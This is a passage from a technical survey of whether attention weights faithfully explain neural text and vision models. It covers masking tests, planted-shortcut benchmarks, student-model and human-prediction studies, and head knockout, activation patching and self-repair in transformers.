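| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
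| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI, one fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention has the highest average on five of the eight datasets, though several of these leads are within the margin of error. It is clearly worse than integrated gradients on SST. On Anemia its 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.5, so it may be barely better than random. No measure was best in every case, and Madsen and colleagues advise testing the candidate measures for each task and model.

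On bAbI stories with two facts, attention and gradients ranked words very differently, with a τ of only 0.17, yet both do well in this test. (The two groups calculated gradients somewhat differently.) Madsen and colleagues found that the largest drops in performance tended to come when the first 10 or 20% of words were masked, and that the rankings became noisy after that. Attention and gradients seem to have disagreed mostly about words that didn't matter, at least on this task.

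The test can underrate a measure because masking can give away the correct label. Suppose a measure always marks "bad" as important in negative reviews but not in positive ones, such as "not bad at all". Researchers then mask the word only in the negative reviews, and the next network can learn that a review still containing "bad" is positive. Madsen and colleagues say that this can only make a measure look less faithful than it is.

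The other limitation is that every step trains a new network, so the scores describe an architecture on a task rather than any single trained model. A fixed list of words such as "great" and "awful" might also score well on film reviews, even though it contains no information about any network. A high score therefore shows that attention in such networks tends to find words that are useful for the task. A developer who wants to know why her network rejected a particular review needs a different test.

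### Shortcuts with a known answer

A heatmap is easier to judge when researchers know in advance which words the network used. Bastings and colleagues arrange this by adding artificial examples to a real dataset, each containing a made-up token that serves as a shortcut to the label. In the simplest version, one token always means negative and another always means positive. In harder versions, a token determines the label only when a second one is also present, or the label depends on the order of two tokens. Networks learn such shortcuts from ordinary data too. BERT classifiers trained on IMDb, for instance, largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating like "3 out of 10".

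Bastings and colleagues then check that the network uses the shortcut. On artificial test texts, networks trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. The networks trained with the shortcut must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens at the top.

They tested four families of importance measures this way but did not test attention. The size of the gradient worked very well for BERT, where at least 99% of its top-ranked tokens were correct in seven of nine tests. With a recurrent network, it typically found only half the tokens of a two-token shortcut. Multiplying the gradient by the input found all the single-token shortcuts in the recurrent networks, but its precision in BERT ranged from 29 to 59%. So a method that passes an easy test on one architecture may fail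 on another architecture or on a slightly harder shortcut.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test that did include attention. They took 12,000 beer reviews and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original text could predict them. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its attention while making up 7.9% of the words, so giving every word equal weight would have highlighted them almost as well.

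In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were either all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the useful articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention across eleven training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Attention evidently concentrated on the useful articles in some runs but not in others, although every network was over 97% accurate. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention, and the useless ones received about as much.

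This is the clearest evidence that the heatmap of an unaltered network can miss the words the network relies on. A developer who looked at the highlighted words would not discover that the network relied only on articles. The result probably has more to do with recurrent encoders than with attention itself, because a recurrent encoder can carry information about "the" into the hidden states of other words. In the same experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained networks that select some words and then classify using only those, and with one exception, these networks selected the articles almost perfectly.

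Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid existing test, but warn that a network may behave quite differently on texts without one. The random labels are also an extreme case, since real reviews contain many words that bear on the verdict. Zhou and colleagues conclude that before analysing a real model, developers should train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method finds it. This advice applies even if the test case is not typical.

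### Words that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap of them can't show whether a word is evidence for or against a prediction. In the constructed review "brilliant, superb, slow start", "start" has the second-largest weight, but deleting it raises the probability of a positive verdict from 0.924 to 0.959. Its position score is only 1, so it was pulling down the weighted average, which was 2.5.

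Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, they removed the word or image region with the largest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the heatmap shows reasons for the prediction, confidence should fall, so they counted a rise as a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an item. The table also includes versions that multiply each attention weight by its gradient, or by only part of the gradient.

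| Measure | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention times the gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention times the gradient's sign | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention times the gradient's size | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Attention alone was wrong in 28 to 40% of cases. One Yelp review praises "good service" but complains of "horrible garbage", and the model classified it as negative. Both phrases had positive attention weights, though "good service" must have counted against a negative classification.

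Liu and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the missing sign, but the last row suggests that this is only part of it. Multiplying by the size of the gradient, which contains no information about direction, removed three quarters of the violations on AG News, more than the sign did. The size can only help by changing which word ranks first. So in many of the violations, the most heavily attended word may have had so little effect that removing it could move the confidence either way.

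Liu and colleagues compared their test with several common measures of faithfulness and found that those measures gave about the same scores to explanations with and without violations. One reason may be that the measures average over many words, which would hide a mistake about the top word. Violations also became more common as the researchers added layers to the networks, so they may be a particular problem for transformers, which usually have many layers.

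Attention weights don't show whether a word in a film review pushes the model's prediction toward positive or negative. A reader can often fill in the direction herself because she knows what "horrible" means, but she is then assuming that the word affects the prediction as she would expect, which is what she wanted to find out.

### Why use attention at all?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask both sides of the debate why anyone should use attention to score the importance of input words when other methods exist. They observe that papers on attention as explanation rarely say who the explanation is for. The implied reader is usually a developer who wants to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction. Saliency methods, such as gradients and deletion, were designed for this. They usually follow the whole path from the input words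 to the output, whereas attention describes a single point along it. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, because if gradients are the standard, researchers could use them instead.

Convenience is a weak reason to use attention instead of gradients, because gradients take only one line of code and one additional pass through the network, backwards from the output.

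Bastings and Filippova themselves name cases where attention is worth studying. Researchers may want to know what the mechanism does inside a network, rather than which words mattered. They also cite an experiment in which people finished a task faster with highlights from attention trained on human-marked examples than with random highlights. Some researchers object that the debate has concentrated on text classifiers, which can often work without attention, and that translation would be a fairer test. But Bastings and Filippova cite work on translation in which saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

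They conclude that no argument in favour of attention is possible when a developer wants to find the relevant words. Later results suggest this is too sweeping. In Recursive ROAR, attention matched or beat the gradient-based methods on most datasets, without extra computation. Integrated gradients needs about 50 times the computation of a plain gradient, and did worse than random masking on SNLI. Madsen and colleagues add that attention concentrates on fewer words than the other measures, which may make it easier for people to understand.

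The shortcut experiments still favour saliency methods, provided the developer picks the right one for her model. For BERT, the size of the gradient worked well, but the gradient times the input worked badly. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method and acknowledge that some saliency methods have proved unreliable. They also note that a list of word scores can't show how words combine, so it explains a prediction only in a narrow sense. This limit applies to attention as well.

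### Transformers since 2025

Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but gave it no attention score, because there was no agreed way to combine its many heads into one ranking. More recent comparisons generally use the last layer's attention, the average over layers, or attention rollout, one of the two methods that Abnar and Zuidema proposed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the rollout formula as

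$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each layer of a transformer adds the result of attention to the vector already at that position. Rollout therefore assumes that half of the new vector comes from the old one, and the other half from wherever the layer attended. Multiplying the layers together traces these shares back to the input words.

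Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared last-layer attention with seven other methods of scoring words on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They blanked out words at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and measured how far the model's next-word predictions shifted. One test kept the high-scoring words to check whether they were enough to produce the original prediction. The other removed those words to check whether the prediction changed.

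Huang and Chan first corrected a bias in the existing version of these tests. A method that gave high scores overall kept more words, and did better for that reason alone. On IMDb, random scores kept about 80 words while attention kept 17, and random scores beat attention 0.132 to 0.052. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same share of words, then averaged over many different shares.

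In the corrected test of keeping words, attention did clearly better than random scores, averaging 0.493 on one model and 0.461 on the other, against 0.427 and 0.365. It was close to the best methods, which reached 0.505 and 0.467. In the test of removing words, attention did no better than random scores, with 0.768 and 0.507 against 0.779 and 0.499.

The first of those removal averages depends heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The scores for that model run from about 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ, but none exceeds 0.82 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, attention would average 0.567 and random scores 0.502, which would put attention among the best methods. On the other model, leaving out BoolQ changes little, and attention stays at chance level. So whether last-layer attention marks the words a language model depends on seems to vary with the model and the task, much as it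 did for recurrent classifiers.

Two other comparisons are consistent with this. *DePass* (2025) proposes a method that splits a model's internal vectors into contributions from each input word. In Llama-2-13b, this method was much better than attention at finding words whose removal hurt the prediction, but attention-based methods did slightly better when the model kept only the top-ranked words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested several kinds of attention, gradients and other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Several were competitive when the answer lay in one short stretch of text, as in factual questions, but only the paper's own method remained faithful when the evidence was spread over a whole IMDb review. Each paper introduced one of the methods it tested, so the rankings deserve some caution. Still, duplicated evidence would explain the pattern, because the words with the most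 attention may be enough to support a prediction even when other words can support it just as well without them.

People still use raw attention to explain models, including those that process images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, notes that people often explain vision transformers by displaying the last layer's attention to each patch of a picture. Newer methods mostly combine attention with other information. Some send the output's score backwards through every layer, including those without attention, and others multiply attention by gradients.

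Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, is of the second kind. For each word, it multiplies an attention-based weight by the vector that the weight applies to and by the gradient of the output with respect to the result of attention. In the small classifier, with its ordinary attention weights, this product would be exactly $\alpha_t s_t$, the contribution of each word in the constructed reviews. In a model with dozens of layers, it only approximates that contribution. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models in the test of removing words, but on one of them it beat random scores by only 0.520 to 0.499.

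## Whether seeing attention helps to predict the model

Researchers have tested whether attention is informative by giving attention weights to simple networks, to models that learn to imitate the original, and to people. The weights usually helped the networks but mostly did not help people.

### Attention as a guide for a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter built a deliberately limited classifier. They replaced the recurrent encoder and the part that computes attention with a small layer that processes each word without access to its neighbours. The network averages the results and classifies the text. The researchers supply fixed weights for this average for every text, in both training and testing.

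They compared four sources of weights: equal weights, weights the simple network learned itself, weights from the ordinary LSTM (the base model), and weights from an adversary trained to copy the base model's outputs while attending elsewhere. The table gives the simple network's F1 score with each.

| Source of the weights | IMDb | SST | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
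| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Base model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Trained adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simple network performed better with the base model's attention weights than with weights it learned for itself. With the base model's weights, it did as well on IMDb as the full LSTM, which scored 0.902, and it beat an LSTM with uniform attention on all four datasets. Because a network with a different design can use the base model's weights, they are not arbitrary.

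The simple network mostly predicted poorly with the adversary's weights. On IMDb the adversary scored 0.905, but its weights helped the simple network much less than equal weights did. A classifier that called every review positive would score about 0.67 on IMDb and SST, so the simple network's 0.700 on IMDb is only slightly better than that, and its 0.592 on SST is worse. The Diabetes result is harder to interpret because that adversary's own F1 had dropped to 0.690, from the base model's 0.775, which means it hadn't fully preserved the outputs it was supposed to copy.

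Anemia is the only dataset where the adversary's weights worked as well as the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that positive cases dominate this dataset and tend to contain a few telling words, which makes useful attention hard to replace. The adversary also stayed somewhat closer to the base model, with an average JSD of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That gap is small, so the telling words are probably the more important reason.

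This test compares the simple network's predictions with the correct labels, not with the base model's outputs. It therefore shows that attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but not how the base model reached its predictions. The weights may also carry part of the prediction, because they come from an LSTM that has processed the whole text. If a mixed review contains both "loved" and "boring", a large weight on "loved" may already reflect that the LSTM encoded the review as positive overall, and the simple network receives that weight at test time.

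### What the attended hidden states reveal

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang studied hidden states instead of words in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They wanted to know whether the hidden states with the largest weights are also the ones that reveal most about the model's output. They measured this with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

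$$I(C;Y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\,\ln\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two quantities are unrelated. A hidden state in their recurrent networks consists of 256 numbers and almost never occurs twice, so they could not simply count how often each state goes with each output. They estimated the mutual information in five steps:

1. For each text, they ranked the hidden states by attention weight.
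2. They collected the top-ranked state from every text into one group, the second-ranked states into another, and so on.
3. They sorted the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters of similar vectors and replaced each state with its cluster label, $C$. For two-class tasks they also sorted the model's outputs into five clusters, $Y$. For other tasks, $Y$ was the predicted class.
4. For each rank, they computed the mutual information between $C$ and $Y$.
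5. They compared the order of these values with the order of the average attention weights, using a version of Kendall's τ in which mismatches among the largest weights count more.

Across all datasets and three kinds of encoder, τ averaged 0.80 for additive attention, which computes each score with a small neural network, as Bahdanau and colleagues did, but only 0.45 for dot-product attention. It was highest, at 0.92, for additive attention with a recurrent encoder. Transformers use dot-product attention, but the classifiers in this study had one attention layer and a simplified scoring function, so 0.45 is weak evidence of how a transformer's heads behave.

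The agreement could arise because attention learns to find informative states, or because the encoder learns to put information wherever the weights are large. When Wen and colleagues kept the hidden states fixed and trained a new attention component, τ stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and retrained the encoder, τ fell on every dataset, by between 0.07 and 1.70. This suggests that the attention component learns to find informative states.

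They also noticed that τ tended to be lower in networks whose weights were nearly equal. Replacing softmax with a function that usually gives more uneven weights raised τ or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 networks. People should therefore not rely much on small differences between the colours of a heatmap. A high τ also doesn't guarantee that the heatmap of any single review is right, because τ is estimated from whole datasets. A hidden state can also reveal the output without having contributed to it.

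### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Wen and colleagues repeated their measurement on classifiers trained as adversaries, and τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. Even after this training had pushed attention away from the base model's, it still went to informative hidden states. This seems to conflict with the guide test, where adversarial weights were mostly poor guides.

One possible explanation, which neither group tested, is that the adversary moves its attention to other hidden states that carry the same evidence but sit at words that are less useful on their own. If the adversary attends to "time" in "what a waste of time", and the hidden state there also encodes "waste", Wen and colleagues' method will count that state as informative. But the simple network in the guide test has no recurrent encoder, so it receives only a large weight on the word "time", which doesn't help it judge a film.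 This explanation is plausible because Mohankumar and colleagues measured high similarity between hidden states in ordinary LSTM classifiers.

The adversaries also differed. The average JSD from the base model on SST was 0.32 in Wen and colleagues' experiment and 0.62 in the guide test, and on IMDb 0.48 and 0.62. Milder adversaries should change τ less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on AG News the JSD was 0.66 and τ fell by only 0.05. Running both tests on the same adversaries would show how much each explanation contributes.

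### Student models

We can also measure what attention conveys by testing whether a recipient can use it to reproduce a classifier's outputs. In *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), an explainer selects a few words from a text and passes them, without their order, to a simple linear classifier called the layperson, which must recover the original classifier's output from those words alone. Explainers based on attention generally did better than those based on gradients or deletion.

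An explainer could cheat at this game with a code like the one in Bai and colleagues' networks. For example, it could select the opening words of every positive review and the words just after them in every negative one. When Treviso and Martins trained explainers specifically for the game, they guarded against this by banning common function words and usually hiding the classifier's prediction from the explainer.

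Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, withheld explanations at test time so that they could not give away the answer. They trained student models to imitate a teacher, a BERT classifier trained on IMDb, using reviews labelled with the teacher's predictions. For some students, the training data also included explanations, which marked the 10% of each review's tokens with the largest attention weights in the teacher. The researchers either pulled the student's own attention towards those tokens or trained the student to predict which tokens they were. All students then predicted the teacher's output on new reviews.

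The table shows how often the student and the teacher agreed, in percent. The first column of results uses the method that adjusts the student's attention, and the other two use the prediction task.

| Tokens marked in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, 8,000 reviews | Recurrent student without attention, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 94.9 | 71.1 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 94.5 | 75.8 |
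| A code for the verdict | 82.8 | 93.8 | 77.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.6 | 78.1 |

For the BERT students, attention was the most helpful of the seven explanation methods in every setting. It added about two percentage points, whereas random tokens changed the result by less than one. The recurrent student gained seven points from attention but 4.7 from random tokens, so most of its improvement came from having an extra training task, and only about 2.3 points came from where the teacher attended.

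With a transformer, researchers must decide how to combine the heads before they can show a student anything. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, let the students' success decide. They gave each head a coefficient, combined the heads accordingly, trained a student with the result, and adjusted the coefficients so that the student would imitate the teacher better. The teacher itself stayed unchanged. It was a small transformer with 48 heads, and the task was again IMDb. These are median rates of agreement over five students:

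| Attention shown to the student | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Average of the last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Average of all heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Learned combination | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

Attention from the last layer didn't help students with 500 or 1,000 reviews, though it helped a great deal with 2,000. When the task was rating translations, the average of all heads raised the correlation between the student's and the teacher's ratings from 0.746 to 0.812, while the last layer raised it only to 0.749. For image classification, even the learned combination added less than two points. A poor result for one way of displaying attention therefore doesn't show that the model's attention as a whole is uninformative.

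### Information about the task or about the model

A student may improve because attention shows which words matter in film reviews generally, or because it shows how this particular teacher judges them. Pruthi and colleagues' experiments show that the first can be enough to improve accuracy. They trained students on reviews that people had labelled, and marked the passages that people had highlighted as reasons. With 600 reviews, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5%. These students had no teacher model to imitate, so they had learned the task better.

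Some arithmetic helps to separate the two. Suppose there are two labels and the teacher is right in a share $a$ of cases. Let $r$ be the share of the teacher's correct verdicts that the student reproduces, and $w$ the share of its mistakes. Their rate of agreement is

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

A student that always gave the correct label, but had no information about the teacher, would have $r = 1$ and $w = 0$, so it would agree with the teacher at a rate of $a$. Fernandes and colleagues' teacher was right on about 91% of film reviews, so such a student would agree with it about 91% of the time. Their best students agreed with it 91.5 to 92.8% of the time, which is hardly more. Nearly all of the large gain over students without explanations could therefore come from information about the task. The learned combination of heads also matched the words that people had marked as reasons better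 than the average of all heads did, which is further evidence for this.

Pruthi and colleagues' teacher was right 93.5% of the time, and the BERT student trained on 8,000 reviews with attention explanations agreed with it 96.6% of the time. Even if that student matched every correct answer ($r = 1$), it must also have reproduced at least 48% of the teacher's mistakes. The minimum for the student without explanations is 22%. This suggests that attention conveyed something about the teacher itself, but the true shares could be higher than these minimums, and some reviews are confusing enough to mislead any model. Reporting $w$, the share of mistakes reproduced, would give a clearer answer.

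A more recent experiment separates the two kinds of information by swapping explanations between models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three language models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage. Another language model, the judge, then predicted each model's answer to the second question, with or without a model's explanation of its answer to the first. Seeing Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's rate of exact matches by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's own answers. The same reasoning raised the rate by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit didn't depend on which model had written the explanation.

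Hong and Roth left attention out, partly because there is no standard way to turn it into an explanation of generated text and partly because its faithfulness is disputed. But their swap would work well for attention. Researchers could train students to imitate one classifier using the attention of another, trained on the same data from a different random seed. If those students did just as well as students given the first classifier's own attention, the attention would have conveyed only information about the task.

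Two of their other results are relevant to heatmaps, although they scored the text by perturbing it instead of using attention. Naming the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 points, but naming the most influential word changed them by only −1.1 to 0.6 points. They also repeated the comparison with student models, and the students' gains from these highlighted passages correlated weakly or negatively with the judge's. An explanation that helps in training may therefore be of little use to a reader, and vice versa.

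### Whether people predict a model better

Studies with people have often used visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 online workers. Each judged 100 image-question pairs, 50 for practice and 50 as a test. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Maps of the model's attention to the image and the question made no statistically significant difference to how well people did either task, whether they saw the maps throughout, only in practice or only in the test.

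Feedback helped much more. When workers learned after each practice item what the model had done, their accuracy at predicting failures rose by 13 points from 62.7%, and their accuracy at predicting exact answers rose from 21.3% to 51.1%. They noticed, for instance, that the model was bad at detailed counting. So workers could learn to predict this model better, but seeing its attention maps didn't measurably help them do so.

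Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, found a likely reason. People again had to predict whether a model, this time a small transformer, would answer correctly. They were right 57.2% of the time without attention maps (3,300 ratings) and 56.9% with them (3,000 ratings). People tended to expect a correct answer when the model attended to the relevant part of the picture. But its attention matched where people look about equally well for right answers (a correlation of 0.32) and wrong ones (0.31). The maps showed where the model attended, but not whether it had correctly identified what was there, which people needed to know to predict its answers. For example, the model attended to a dump truck but called it a pickup.

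Ray and colleagues then chose the head whose attention differed most between right and wrong answers, and added a second map of regions likely to cause errors. People's accuracy in predicting the model rose to 60.0%. The second map came from a separate network trained to predict the model's failures, so we can't attribute the whole gain to attention. People got better at spotting wrong answers (up from 49% to 60%) but worse at recognising right ones (down from 64% to 60%).

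In a test with text, Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with the teacher's verdicts and highlighted words, then asked them to predict its verdicts on 20 more without highlights. They chose the reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them. Someone who judged every review correctly and assumed the teacher did too would score only about 50%, so the test is a good measure of what workers know about the model. Workers who had seen words highlighted by attention averaged 69%, and those who had seen random words highlighted averaged 75%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). But a study that couldn't establish a six-point difference had little chance of detecting the gains of about two points that attention gave BERT students.

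An uninformative heatmap can also make people worse at predicting a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict an image classifier from a few examples. One group saw maps of visually striking regions, which had nothing to do with the classifier, and predicted it less well than people who saw no maps. This comparison didn't involve the classifier's attention, but the result is a reason for studies of attention heatmaps to include a group that sees no heatmaps as well as one that sees random ones. If random heatmaps lower people's scores, people shown attention could score higher than that group even if attention didn't help them.

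Many studies ask people whether they find attention helpful instead of testing what they learned from it. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each with help from a transformer. The experts rated its highlighted words at about 3 out of 5 at best, but gave its predicted probability more than 4. Their ratings also depended on the display. For systematic reviews, the same attention weights averaged 2.58 when shown as coloured backgrounds and 1.75 when shown as bars under the words. Such ratings are useful for designing an interface, but they can't show whether the experts became better at predicting what the classifier would do.

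Most of these studies give people a fixed set of examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes letting participants edit a text and see how the prediction and the explanation change, and then asking them to edit texts to lower the model's confidence.

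## Switching off and redirecting attention heads in transformers

In a transformer, unlike in Jain and Wallace's classifier, a change in attention can affect many later heads and layers. Researchers therefore have to choose which part of the computation to alter and check how this affects the rest of the model.

### Knockout, patching and biasing

A *knockout* removes an attention link or a whole head. To cut the link from one position to another, researchers set its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. To knock out a head, they replace its output vector. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out that replacing it with zeros is arbitrary, because later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output, and instead uses the head's average output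 over similar sentences. Other researchers use the head's output on an unrelated text.

*Activation patching* copies a vector from one run of the model into another. Researchers run the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one that leads to a different answer. They then insert a vector from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how much of the clean output returns. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, the effect is

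$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the vector restores the clean output completely, and 0 means that it changes nothing.

*Biasing* adds a constant $\delta$ to the attention scores of chosen positions before the softmax, which multiplies their weights by $e^{\delta}$ relative to the other positions. In the example "what a waste", the scores 0, 0 and 1 gave the weights 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. Adding 1 to the score of "what" changes the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

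Biasing attention or cutting an attention link changes where the model attends. Switching off a head also removes the head's entire output, so the resulting damage does not show that the attention pattern was responsible.

### A link that nothing else can replace

In some transformers, a single attention link is necessary. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models on balanced strings of brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. The models had two layers with one head each, and the strings used 20 to 40 kinds of bracket. At a closing bracket, the second-layer head put about 98% or more of its weight on the matching opening bracket. Equal weights would have given that bracket less than 2%.

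On the harder versions of the task, cutting that one link lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points for brackets at least ten positions apart. This left accuracy between 2 and 5%, about what a model would get by guessing the kind of bracket. Cutting a randomly chosen link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

A linear readout of the models' internal vectors could also estimate how many brackets were open (correlation 0.67) and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure (correlation 0.35). Removing the directions that encoded the number of open brackets had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions. Removing eight directions that encoded distance lowered accuracy by 0.015, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.485. Being able to read information from a model therefore does not show that the model's output depends on it.

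However, the readouts used vectors from the last layer, after attention had fetched the matching bracket. Sharma and colleagues also removed the same kind of information from the queries and keys, the vectors the head uses to compute its attention scores. The weight on the matching bracket then fell by 0.78 or more, so the model probably does use this information to work out where to attend.

The link is necessary because only the opening bracket shows which kind of bracket must close it. A film review usually contains several signs of its verdict, so a classifier can often do without any one of them. The models are also tiny, and the task always depends on a single earlier symbol, which may favour sharply focused attention.

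Even here, a knockout can miss the important link. One model, trained from a different random seed, fetched the matching bracket in its first layer instead of its second. Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference among four models they trained to match a verb to its subject. Cutting the link between the two words in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three models, but in the fourth they had to cut it in both layers.

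### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, predicts the next name in a sentence. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John visited a shop together and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They found three heads, which they called name movers, that attend from the end of the sentence to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised the model's score for that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

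When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, even though an observer would reasonably conclude that the model answers "Mary" because these heads attend to "Mary". Other heads had taken over. The researchers selected the eight with the most direct influence after the knockout and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already closely resembled name movers before the knockout.

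Other heads in the same model show that we cannot tell what a head does from its attention pattern alone. Two heads attend to names much as the name movers do, but they *lower* the score of the name they attend to. Four others attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They pass on information about the first "John" that keeps the name movers from attending to it. A heatmap of these four heads would highlight "John", although they help the model predict "Mary".

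Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for this behaviour, which researchers now call *self-repair*.

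### Used or needed

Researchers can test whether a model uses a head by measuring the head's *direct effect*, which is how much the output changes when they replace the head's contribution and hold every other component at its normal value. The *total effect* also includes how later components respond to the replacement. If a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, the model uses it but can produce nearly the same output without it, because later components compensate.

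Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

A logit is the model's score for a possible next token before the softmax, and DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token. Suppose a head's DE is 0.5, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have made up for 60% of the loss.

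This is another case of pre-emption, like Suzy's rock with Billy's right behind it. Measuring the direct effect resembles the test in Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, because it removes the name movers while keeping the backup heads as they were in the original run. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that their framework could help decide which component is responsible for an output.

In that study, the researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Self-repair was strongest at the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model gave the correct token a higher score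 after losing a head that had supported it.

Measuring only the direct effect on the output would also miss most of what some heads do. The four heads that keep the name movers from attending to "John", for example, work by influencing other heads. A researcher has to trace the effect of such a head through the components that use its output.

A direct effect can also fail to reach the final output. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with a toy model in which one component contributes $x$ and a later one always cancels it by contributing $-x$, so removing the first doesn't change the output. In another toy model, the later component contributes nothing unless the first is removed, in which case it replaces it in full. The total effect is zero in both models, but only the second has a backup.

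### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair needs no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and no later component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

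$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the rescaling repairs 38% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

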